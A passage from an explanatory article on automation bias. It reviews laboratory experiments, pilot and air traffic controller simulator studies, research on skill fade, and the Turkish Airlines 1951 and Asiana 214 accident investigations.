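Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the disparity "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall across the 100 events. Skitka's averages show where the aid helped and where it hurt. She does not report the unaided students' score on the six events with wrong advice, but it can be calculated from their total.

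| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with aid | Average correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about 6 fewer when it failed. If a mistake during one of its failures did more than 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, which is quite possible in a cockpit, the aid would have done more harm than good.

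The scoring also slightly inflates the unaided students' results. Any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it, while ordinary events required a correct response. This may partly explain why the unaided students scored 97% on the six unannounced events but only 82% on the ordinary ones. It does not explain the gap between the two groups, since the same rule applied to both.

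The students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its recommendations were correct when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong advice, even though they believed that nearly one recommendation in five was wrong. Telling them that the aid was imperfect would not have helped much, because they already believed it was.

Skitka's questionnaire offers some support for the idea that people share responsibility with a machine. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Students who thought the aid often gave wrong advice made fewer commission errors. But the students all answered after the flights, and someone who had followed the aid for an hour might have said that monitoring was the aid's job even if that was not why they followed it.

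Saving effort is an equally good explanation. Checking a recommendation took attention away from the joystick task, and Skitka describes no penalty for pressing a button unnecessarily. A student who pressed whatever the aid suggested would have been right most of the time. Pilots and traders can lose much more by following wrong advice, so the 65% figure is probably a poor guide to how often they would follow it.

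Skitka also tested whether a second person reduces these errors. 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews, with one student as pilot and the other as copilot. The copilot had to help watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real copilot's other work. The crews did not make significantly fewer omission or commission errors than the students working alone. On average, crews made 1.9 omission errors and 3.3 commission errors out of a possible six each. Warning students about automation bias reduced only the commission errors.

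If two people each had a 40% chance of missing an event and watched independently, both would miss it only 16% of the time. The pairs missed events far more often than that. Perhaps each person relied on the other, or the arithmetic kept the copilots too busy to watch. Either could happen in an airliner, where the second pilot also has other work.

Skitka's experiments mixed missing warnings with wrong recommendations, and the students knew to expect both. An experiment that Wickens and colleagues published in 2015 compared the two kinds of error the first time an aid failed. Participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. After being right for several trials, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. The wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than the missing one, which reduced it somewhat and slowed people down.

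People waiting for a diagnosis can tell when it fails to arrive and start working on the problem, but a wrong diagnosis looks just like a correct one. Missing warnings can still do harm because they are harder to notice than a missing diagnosis. In Skitka's simulation, the aid was also silent when nothing was happening, so students had no reason to start looking when it failed to warn them. A silent alarm is therefore a different problem from a diagnostic program that displays "no result", even though neither gives advice.

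### Does more automation make failures worse?

Designers usually choose how much to automate rather than whether to automate at all. A trading program, for example, could only estimate the cost of an order, recommend a way to execute it, or execute it too. One theory is that the more a machine does, the more it helps when it works and the more it hurts when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

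A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the degrees within each experiment, then used Kendall's tau to measure whether performance rose or fell as automation increased. Tau is 1 if performance rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

| Outcome | Average tau as automation increases |
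|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after people take the task back | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and less work, but also with a poorer grasp of the situation and worse performance after the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely to appear when the automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In the trading example, that is the step from estimating a cost to recommending how to execute the order.

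Tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large. A value of −0.34 does not mean that people perform 34% worse, and two experiments can have the same tau even if one found a small loss in performance and the other a severe one. Unlike the Skitka experiment, the figure for performance after a breakdown measures how well people do a task by hand once the automation has completely stopped. Someone can notice such a breakdown at once but still handle it badly.

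In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) argued that the evidence for the theory was weak in complex work. They tested its predictions with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. In a response to the researcher David Kaber, they also questioned whether experiments on simple systems can predict performance in any reasonably complex one. In their view, the two differ in kind, so researchers should study complex work directly and base their design principles on those findings.

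Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the theory in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Three of them had worked on the meta-analysis. They argued that the simulation, the measures and the results all limited what Jamieson and Skraaning could conclude.

The theory predicts a trade-off, so a fair test needs automation that clearly helps when it works. If a higher degree of automation makes no difference to routine work, perhaps because the operators do not rely on it, there is no reason to expect its failure to hurt them. But defenders of the theory cannot dismiss every realistic study in which automation has little effect, because designers need to know if experts commonly work in a way that makes the degree of automation unimportant.

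A better test would use licensed operators or pilots and two degrees of automation, and would first confirm that the higher degree improves routine performance. Each crew would then face one unexpected failure, the same in both conditions, and researchers would record separately when the crew noticed it and how well they took over. If the higher degree improved routine work without making crews slower to notice the failure or worse at taking over, that would be strong evidence against the lumberjack theory. If it did make them slower or worse, that would contradict Jamieson and Skraaning's claim that realistic work is different.

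Such a test would need about 40 crews in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% of crews noticing the failure to 50%. Professional crews are scarce and simulator time is expensive, so studies are likely to be small, and a small study that finds no difference is weak evidence against the theory. For now, the meta-analysis supports the trade-off mainly for people doing simplified tasks, and it is still unclear whether it affects experienced crews as much.

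### Students, short sessions and frequent failures

The percentages from these experiments do not apply directly to cockpits or trading rooms, where the real rates may be higher or lower. Students have less skill than professionals, know less about how the equipment fails, and have nothing at stake, so they may miss failures that a pilot would catch. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviewed the experiments and concluded that experts show complacency too, and that simple practice does not remove it.

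Frequent failures should have the opposite effect and keep people more alert than they would be at work. Skitka's aid made 12 errors in about 67 minutes, or one every five or six minutes, a rate no airline would accept in an autopilot. The students also knew they were in an experiment and that the machine would sometimes be wrong. If 41% of failures can go unnoticed under those conditions, people may miss a larger share with a machine that has worked for years.

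The sessions were also short. Thackray and Touchstone's students and the 1993 participants each spent two hours with a computer, so neither experiment could show what happens when someone checks a little less each month because nothing has ever gone wrong.

Researchers can use partially automated cars to study how people supervise a machine outside the laboratory. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but this finding was not consistent. Results also differed on whether automation changed drivers' mental workload. Automation does not seem to draw attention away in every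 setting, even when the person is free to look elsewhere.

None of these experiments used a trading task. A trader who supervises several algorithms while talking to clients has the kind of competing work that made the 1993 participants miss failures, so traders could plausibly miss them too. But traders may also have seen many small failures, such as rejected orders and frozen price feeds, which may make them more like the participants whose automation varied in reliability. Only research on traders can show which effect matters more.

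## Simulator tests with pilots and air traffic controllers

Airline pilots know what a failing engine looks like on the instruments and have practiced dealing with one, which gives them an advantage over students when a machine gives bad advice. But they have also spent thousands of hours with automation that was nearly always right, so their expertise could either protect them against automation bias or make it worse. Simulators let researchers find out which by testing professionals on realistic equipment.

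### Which engine to shut down

Pilots use checklists to avoid skipping steps, and by the late 1980s accident investigators had blamed several crashes partly on crews who used them badly. A computer can track skipped items. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, tested two computer versions against paper in a NASA simulator. One version required the crew to acknowledge each completed item. The other sensed which items were complete and marked them off itself. Twelve crews from a major airline flew a routine trip of four short flights. Degani and Palmer saw a possible drawback in the automatic version, because it duplicated the crew's own monitoring.

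In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied how crews decided whether to shut down an engine. Both engines had problems. The automatic checklist called for shutting down the one with a fire warning, but the instruments showed that this engine was recovering and the other was in worse condition. With the automatic checklist, 75% of crews shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews using paper. Crews with the automatic checklist also discussed less information before deciding.

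These percentages probably describe very few crews. If they come from Degani and Palmer's twelve crews, divided equally among three checklists, then three of four crews made the mistake with the automatic checklist and one of four with paper. Even if the checklist had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large in that direction about 24% of the time. The experiment is better evidence that professional crews can make this error than that the automatic checklist made it three times as common. The decision was hard even without misleading automation, since one crew in four chose the wrong engine with paper.

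### A fire warning without a fire

In a larger experiment, published in 1998 as *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 pilots who flew airliners with computerized displays. Each pilot flew alone in a simulator. Sometimes the automation failed to carry out an instruction, such as a change of altitude, and no warning appeared. The pilots could discover the failure only by comparing the displays with the instructions they had given. They missed up to 55% of these failures.

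The same pilots also received a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, the displays were modeled on those of the Boeing 747-400, and the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. None of those signs appeared, but every pilot shut the engine down. Even with a sample this small, the result suggests that more than about 80% of pilots would do the same under those conditions.

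Shutting down the engine does not by itself prove that the pilots trusted the warning too much, because it may still have been a reasonable choice. An airliner can fly safely with one engine off, while an engine fire can destroy the aircraft. Suppose that ignoring a real fire is 100 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine. A pilot should then shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire is above about 1%, and might do so even after noticing that the other signs were missing.

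The pilots' memories are stronger evidence. 67% of the pilots remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that had not been there. A pilot who had shut down the engine as a precaution would have had no reason to remember extra evidence, so these pilots seem to have believed that the instruments confirmed the fire. They may have misread the instruments at the time, or filled in the missing signs later when asked to explain their decision. In either case, investigators who interview a crew after a real incident may hear about indications that never appeared, so they need to compare the account with recorded data.

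Mosier and colleagues also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt personally accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back through the results. A sense of responsibility might make people check more, or careful people might both check more and describe themselves as responsible. The instruction's lack of effect is some evidence against the idea that people neglect a machine because responsibility is shared, since making one person answerable should then have helped. But licensed pilots may already have felt so responsible that the instruction added little.

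An airliner has two pilots, and the second might catch what the first misses. Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested this in 2001 with professional crews. Automation bias persisted in the crews, and so did the false memories of a confirmed fire. A second student had not helped either, but professional crews are trained to check each other's work, which makes their result more worrying. The second pilot may not have helped because both pilots see the same warning on the same display. If the warning persuades one of them, it will probably persuade the other, so the second pilot is not an independent check.

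### Advice about ice

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published an experiment in 2001 that measured both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. It involved two kinds of stall caused by ice. Ice on an aircraft's wings can make them stall, meaning they stop producing enough lift, and the pilot should lower the nose and add power. Ice on the tail can make the tail stall, so that it no longer holds the nose up, and the pilot should pull the nose up, retract the flaps and, in some aircraft, reduce power. A pilot who mistakes one for the other will make the stall worse, and there is little time to decide.

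The 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for the nose, power and flaps. Pilots without an aid stalled on 30% of approaches. Pilots with one stalled on 18% of approaches when its information was correct and 89% when it was wrong.

We can use these rates to estimate how accurate such an aid must be to prevent more stalls than it causes. If the aid is right a fraction *a* of the time, pilots who use it will stall 18*a* + 89(1 − *a*) percent of the time. This is below 30% only if *a* is greater than about 0.83.

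| Accuracy of the aid | Stalls per 100 icing encounters | Change from 30 without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 36 | 6 more |
| 83% | 30 | None |
| 95% | 22 | 8 fewer |
| 100% | 18 | 12 fewer |

The table assumes that pilots would follow a 95% accurate aid as readily as they followed the one in the experiment. They would probably follow it more readily, so its rare errors might cause stalls more than 89% of the time. That would barely change the total number of stalls, which would still be about 22 per 100 even if every wrong recommendation caused one. The calculation also counts all stalls as equal, but a stall close to the ground leaves less height for recovery, so the aid's value depends on when its errors occur.

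Sarter and Schroeder also found that wrong information did more harm on the command display than on the status display. This fits the laboratory finding that the drawbacks of automation appear mainly when a machine chooses an action rather than only analyzing information. A pilot who reads "ice on tail" still has to think about what to do, and may notice that the aircraft is behaving as if the ice were on its wings. But a later study by McGuirl and Sarter, which mainly tested whether showing pilots the aid's confidence level helps, did not replicate the status display's advantage. The harm from wrong information is therefore better established than the claim that a status display reduces it.

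### Conflicts that controllers missed

In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published two experiments in which experienced air traffic controllers looked for conflicts between aircraft in a simulator, with and without a program that predicted them. When the program was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. When it missed a conflict, they were less likely to notice that conflict than when they worked without the program.

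Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded the controllers' eye movements. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. This supports the idea that people miss failures because they direct their attention elsewhere. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not control where anyone looked, and less skilled controllers might both look less and miss more. But the eye movement data addresses one of Dekker and Hollnagel's main objections to complacency as an explanation, which was that researchers inferred inattention from the missed failure instead of measuring attention directly.

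Rovira and Parasuraman tested twelve experienced controllers in 2010. With a reliable program, the controllers noticed conflicts faster and more accurately than they did unaided. They noticed only 25% of conflicts when the program failed by missing a conflict, and 50% when it failed by giving a false alarm. Each percentage depends on a handful of events, because there were only twelve controllers and failures were rare. Still, their performance dropped much more than that of Thackray and Touchstone's students, who did almost as well with a failing aid as without one. Unlike the students, real controllers must also accept aircraft into their airspace, hand them over to the next controller and keep records, so they have more reason to leave the comparing to an aid.

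Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight with several difficult automation events. The pilots watched basic flight instruments, such as airspeed and altitude, far more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to confirm a mode they had selected, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

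The pilots' habit is partly reasonable, because airspeed and altitude determine whether the aircraft is safe at that moment. But a pilot who watches only the flight instruments will notice a wrong mode only after the aircraft has begun to leave its intended path. As with the engine gauges in the laboratory, moving the mode display to a better position would not be enough. Some pilots looked at the display and misunderstood it, and they needed to know more about how the modes worked.

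### Which flying skills fade

Noticing an automation failure is only useful if the pilot can then take over the task. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly ordinary and abnormal flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, using different amounts of automation. For each flight, the researchers graded the physical part of flying separately from the thinking it requires.

| Skill | Example | How the pilots did |
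|---|---|---|
| Controlling the aircraft | Holding altitude and speed by hand | Mostly well |
| Scanning instruments | Moving between attitude, speed and altitude often enough | Mostly well |
| Navigation | Keeping track of position without a map display; deciding which step comes next | More frequent and more serious problems |
| Fault diagnosis | Recognizing that an instrument has failed | More frequent and more serious problems |

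Even pilots who said they rarely practiced control and scanning had kept those skills. This partly contradicts Bainbridge's warning that a skilled operator would start to handle controls like a beginner. The results fit much better with her other warning, that people lose the knowledge they need to diagnose faults.

The pattern also fits how pilots use automation. They still fly most takeoffs and landings by hand, so they get some practice at control. But a moving map shows their position on every flight, so they may go years without having to work it out from radio beacons. When the map fails, a pilot might hold the aircraft steady but fly in the wrong direction.

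Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they did not directly measure a decline. Some pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map, while others may have been better earlier in their careers, when nobody had tested them on the same tasks. Sixteen pilots are also too few to rule out a moderate loss of manual skill.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found such a loss in a much larger sample. They randomly selected 126 captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul airline fleets. The pilots flew an instrument approach by hand, following the localizer and glideslope radio beams without guidance from the aircraft's computers. Long-haul pilots followed the beams less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

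The two studies may be compatible, because average deviations from a radio beam show small differences that a grade may miss. A long-haul pilot could drift further from the glideslope than a short-haul colleague and still fly well enough for Casner's graders to call the skill mostly intact.

Long flights, as well as automation, may explain the difference between the fleets, although Haslbeck and Hoermann blamed automation in the title of their paper. Short-haul pilots also use autopilots, but they make several landings in a working day. A long-haul pilot may make only a few in a month, because each flight is long and the crew share the landings. The study therefore shows what happens when pilots fly by hand less often, which both automation and long flights cause. The remedy in both cases would be more practice flying by hand, but turning off the autopilot more often would do little for a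 pilot who makes only two approaches a month.

Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) measured how closely pilots followed the intended path and how they moved the controls. They also found that pilots' very recent flying experience was related to their control technique. Technique can change before accuracy does. For example, a pilot who is out of practice may keep the aircraft on the glideslope by making many large corrections, and have little attention left for the radio or a warning light.

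None of these studies followed the same pilots over several years. Gan and Gan (2026) make a similar point about the evidence on skill loss in general in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, and cite a medical study that comes closer to a before-and-after test. Doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced an AI detection system, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could account for some of the drop.

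Gan and Gan also use a model to explain how an organization could lose skills without anyone being careless. When an automated checker improves, skilled people add less to its work, so paying for their practice becomes less worthwhile. In the model's numerical example, an organization with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for an organization with the weakest. But the organization with the best checker stops routine practice, and when its checker fails, it initially detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the other organization.

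If those rates lasted for the whole of each outage, the better checker would still lead to more detected errors overall unless it was unavailable more than about 19% of the time. In the model, the organization also starts to rebuild its skills once an outage begins, which reduces the loss further. But this is little reassurance to an airline, because pilots who lose the autopilot over an ocean must rely on the skills they already have, and an error then may be far more serious than one the automation catches on an ordinary day.

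The American rules on recent experience cover only part of this problem. As Gan and Gan note, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. A pilot can meet that rule without practicing the skills that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble, navigating without a map and diagnosing a failed instrument. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that figure, it is hard to say how much practice the pilots in these studies were missing.

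### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Casner's pilots did worse on the thinking tasks if they had often thought about unrelated things while the automation was flying. Pilots might lose these skills because their minds wander, or their minds might wander because they understand less of what is going on. In another 2014 study, Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler interrupted 18 airline pilots during simulated flights and asked what they were thinking about.

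With more automation, the pilots thought less about the immediate task (27% of their answers, compared with 50% with less automation). They thought more about the flight as a whole, such as planning ahead (56% compared with 29%), which is the benefit designers hope for. Thoughts unrelated to the flight made up the rest, about 17% with more automation and 21% with less, so there is no sign here that more automation made the pilots' minds wander more.

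How well the flight was going made a bigger difference. When everything was going to plan, 21% of thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 7% when the pilot was having trouble. The figure reached 25% when pilots were not interacting with the automation. Pilots seem to pay less attention when they see no problem, which is sensible if they have judged the situation correctly but dangerous if a failure is hidden and everything only appears to be going to plan.

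In 2015 Casner and Schooler reported that airline pilots did not get worse at routine monitoring the longer they watched, although Mackworth's wartime work had led psychologists to expect a decline. The pilots missed things when other tasks interrupted them. When nothing did, their minds wandered, and they often saved this for moments when it would do no obvious harm. If no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things. Reducing interruptions would therefore remove one cause of missed events but give pilots more opportunity for their minds to wander.

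### Tests of newer advice systems

Researchers have also tested systems that recommend a plan instead of warning of a fault. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) gave 16 air traffic controllers what looked like a computer's solutions to conflicts between aircraft. Some were disguised copies of solutions the same controller had chosen earlier, and others came from a colleague who had solved the problem differently. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them higher and responded to them faster.

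These controllers had their own idea of a good solution and preferred advice that matched it, rather than accepting whatever the machine proposed. The pilots who received the false fire warning had less to compare it with, because a pilot cannot see an engine fire from the cockpit the way a controller can see two aircraft on a radar screen. Experts may therefore be best protected when they can form their own answer before they see the machine's. This protection can fail, because a wrong recommendation may resemble what the expert would have done and a good one may look strange.

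Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how AI could help pilots with a diversion, which means choosing another airport when the planned one is no longer suitable. They compared two kinds of support with 32 professional pilots. One recommended airports once the pilot needed to divert. The other gave relevant information throughout the flight so that the pilot could start considering alternatives earlier. With the continuous information, pilots thought more about matters the system did not cover. They decided faster when they had both kinds of support. But the recommendations could interrupt pilots' own reasoning, which suggests that the timing of advice matters as well as its accuracy.

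Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology designed a system that automatically handles the checklist for an abnormal event (*A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*). In a test with 12 commercial pilots, they compared it with a checklist like the one in the Boeing 787. Their reason for automating the work is that stress, time pressure and competing tasks lead crews to make errors with existing checklists. Reitsma's 2025 dissertation, *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, covers the automation of aircraft systems and flight plans more broadly.

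A test with 12 pilots can show whether a design is usable and saves time, but it can easily miss a rare and dangerous error. Suppose one pilot in ten would follow a wrong instruction from the system. If each of 12 pilots received one wrong instruction, there would be a 28% chance that none followed it, in which case the design would look safe. Researchers would need 29 pilots to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, and many more to compare its frequency between two designs. They would also have to include wrong instructions in the test, since a trial in which the system is always right can measure only its benefits.

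### What happens outside the simulator

Pilots use simulators mainly for training and tests, and they know that something will go wrong there. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) measured how much this expectation affects pilots' responses. They presented 18 airline pilots with three abnormal events that pilots regularly practice, both in the familiar form and unexpectedly. The pilots responded correctly and similarly to the familiar form, but their responses to the unexpected events were less appropriate and varied greatly among pilots.

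The pilots had therefore learned how to respond to each event without learning to recognize it equally well. Many experiments on automation bias share this problem. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots encountered ice on 20 approaches, so the last one hardly surprised them, and results like theirs may be too optimistic.

Other differences could make simulator results too pessimistic. Pilots in experiments often use an unfamiliar aid and have had no time to learn its weaknesses. Those tested alone also have no colleague to consult. A false fire warning may also be more convincing in a simulator than in the air, because pilots expect simulated fires to be part of the exercise. In that case, shutting down the engine may partly reflect years of simulator training in which a fire warning always meant a fire.

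Like laboratory sessions, simulator tests cannot reproduce years of boredom, so they cannot show whether pilots check less often over time. Researchers could compare pilots who are new to an aircraft with colleagues who have flown it for a decade, but the two groups would also differ in age and experience. Following the same pilots for ten years would avoid that problem, but the pilots would know about the study, and the airline might change its aircraft or training before it ended.

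## What airline accident investigations found about monitoring

Accident investigators study real emergencies on flights the crew expected to be ordinary, a situation no simulator can reproduce. Their main evidence comes from two recorders. One stores measurements such as airspeed, thrust and active modes, and the other stores the sounds in the cockpit. From these recordings, investigators can usually work out when each sign of trouble appeared and when someone first spoke or acted, but not where the pilots were looking.

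The crews of Turkish Airlines 1951, Asiana 214 and Sriwijaya Air 182 seem to have missed the failure of a system they trusted. In the Air France 447 accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the crews knew almost at once that something was wrong.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: a faulty altimeter

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board was approaching Amsterdam. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The right one was working, but the left one read −8 feet, as if the aircraft had already landed, and did not register a fault. The autothrottle was using the left altimeter and the autopilot the right.

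The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reports that the autothrottle then entered a mode it normally uses only below 27 feet, in the last moments of a landing, and reduced both engines to idle. The autopilot kept following the glideslope, which required it to raise the nose further and further as the aircraft slowed.

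Three pilots were in the cockpit: a captain who was also the instructor, a first officer who was new to the aircraft and was flying it, and a safety pilot observing. The first sign of trouble was the word RETARD on the mode display. At 750 feet, the speed fell below the selected 144 knots. At 126 knots, the frame of the airspeed indicator changed color and began to flash, and the artificial horizon showed the nose far too high. Nobody reacted until the stick shaker, which shakes the control column shortly before a stall, went off at 460 feet. An aircraft on a normal glideslope takes about 25 seconds to descend from 750 to 460 feet.

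The first officer immediately pushed the control column and the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over, probably interrupting him, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The levers went fully forward nine seconds after the stall warning began, but the aircraft had already stalled about 350 feet above the ground. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

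The Board attributed the loss of thrust to the altimeter fault. It also found that the crew had failed to monitor airspeed and pitch, and had carried out the stall recovery incorrectly. A correct and immediate response to the stick shaker would have kept the aircraft flying. The crew should already have abandoned the approach. In such poor visibility, Turkish Airlines required pilots to do so if they had not finished preparing to land by 1,000 feet, and this crew were still working through the landing checklist when the stick shaker went off.

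Sidney Dekker, who had criticized complacency as a folk model five years earlier, separately studied the crew's behavior for the Board. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, argued that the pilots had to notice something that did not happen. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway while it was above the glideslope, so it needed to descend and slow down at the same time, with its engines idling. For 70 seconds, the autothrottle kept the engines idling as the crew wanted, though for the wrong reason. The problem became visible only when the aircraft reached its landing speed and the thrust levers failed to move forward. The mode display was little help, because the 737 shows RETARD for two different modes, one normal during a descent and the other for touchdown.

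Dekker estimated that the aircraft was below its landing speed for 30 seconds and that the crew spent almost all of that time on the landing checklist. The captain would have read it from a large card. Dekker tried the card in a similar cockpit and found that one of the most plausible ways of holding it hid the captain's airspeed display. Nobody knows how the captain held it, and the first officer's view was probably clear.

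The crew also had reason to feel safe, because they had discussed the left altimeter's odd readings during the descent and were using the right-hand autopilot and flight control computer. According to Dekker, pilots could not have learned from Boeing's training or manuals that the autothrottle still depended on the left altimeter. The crew therefore probably did not know what the fault could affect.

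Of all these accidents, Turkish 1951 is the best evidence that crews miss the failures of a trusted system. Airspeed was displayed in front of both pilots at the controls, but none of the three people in the cockpit reacted for about half a minute. That is far too long to go without an effective airspeed check on final approach. This was clearly an omission error, but the recorder data cannot show whether the pilots neglected the airspeed because they trusted the autothrottle, neglected it because they were busy with the checklist, or looked at it without taking it in.

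The investigators and Boeing disagreed about what the company should have told pilots. In 2004, Boeing had added a warning to a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure, saying that if a radio altimeter was not working, the associated autopilot or autothrottle should not be used for the approach and landing. After the accident, the Board asked whether the same rule should apply when an altimeter failed in flight. Boeing replied that an emergency checklist must start from a failure pilots can readily identify, and this one triggered no alert. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for the warning, but thought Boeing should have found another way to inform pilots.

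Albright, in *Turkish Airlines 1951*, objects that the Dutch investigators blamed Boeing's design and treated the crew as bystanders. By contrast, a member of the Turkish Pilots' Association quoted in DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash* thought the early findings showed the pilots could have done nothing, but the Board's conclusion about the stall recovery contradicts him. According to Wikipedia's *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951*, the *New York Times* claimed in a 2020 investigation that the Dutch investigators had left out or played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and American officials.

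After the accident, Boeing reminded pilots to monitor airspeed and altitude. Dekker objected that this advice ignores decades of research and leaves in place a design in which a single fault can idle both engines. He is right about the design, since some crew will miss this failure if it happens often enough, but the Board's criticism of the crew can still stand because attentive pilots could have caught it.

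### Asiana 214: a mode that did not hold the speed

The automation on Asiana flight 214 worked as its designers intended. The Boeing 777 was landing at San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. A trainee captain with 33.5 hours on the 777 was flying, an instructor on his first flight in that role was monitoring, and a relief first officer sat behind them. The airport's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent themselves. They were too high.

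*Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the trainee pilot unintentionally turned off automatic speed control. To descend faster, he selected a mode called flight level change. But the aircraft was below the 3,000-foot target altitude the crew had already set in case they had to abandon the landing, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose. Moving the levers put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots noticed the change.

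Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, follows the NTSB's full report through the rest of the approach. The crew's target speed was 137 knots.

| Height | Airspeed | Other signs | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 feet | 165 knots | Thrust at idle; HOLD on the mode display | The instructor said "speed", and the trainee set the target to 137 |
| 500 feet | 137 knots | Engines at 24% instead of about 56%; descent too steep | Continued the approach |
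| 219 feet | About 130 knots | Four red lights beside the runway, meaning far too low | The instructor said "It's low", and the trainee raised the nose |
| Between 219 and 39 feet | 120, then 114 knots | Warning sound and light at 120 knots | The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward at 114 knots |
| 39 feet | 103 knots | Stick shaker | The instructor called for a go-around |

About three seconds after the stick shaker began, the aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died.

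At 500 feet, the airspeed was exactly right, and a pilot could have told that it was about to become too low only from the low thrust or the trend in the speed. The aircraft was then 1.3 nautical miles from the runway, roughly 35 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that the crew became aware of the low speed and low path around 15 seconds later, at about 200 feet, but did not start a go-around until they were below 100 feet. Their slow reaction therefore mattered as well as their poor monitoring.

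It also mattered that the trainee was controlling only the pitch by hand and believed the autothrottle was controlling the thrust. When the instructor said "It's low", which could have meant the speed or the height, the trainee apparently took it to mean the height. He raised the nose, and the aircraft slowed further.

The NTSB found that the probable causes of the Asiana Flight 214 crash were the mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and the late go-around. It attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Only the last clearly involves trusting a machine. The workload was heavy, though the crew had partly created it. Boeing's test pilots flew the approach in a simulator, starting from the point where the crew began the final approach, and could not stabilize it by 500 feet without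 descending faster than Asiana allowed.

Asiana admitted that its crew had failed to monitor and maintain a safe speed, but it also blamed the aircraft. AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014) reports that the airline called the low-speed warning system inadequate and said inconsistencies in the automation had disabled a protection against low speed. Asiana also complained, according to KQED, that nothing indicated the autothrottle had stopped maintaining the set speed. The display did show HOLD, but a pilot had to know that in this mode the autothrottle would not keep the speed from falling.

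The trainee did not know this and told investigators he thought the autothrottle was always working. Other Asiana pilots and instructors showed similar misunderstandings in interviews. The NTSB listed two contributing factors: the system's complexity and poor descriptions of it in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation on the accident, also notes that Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and that the trainee, although experienced, lacked critical flying skills.

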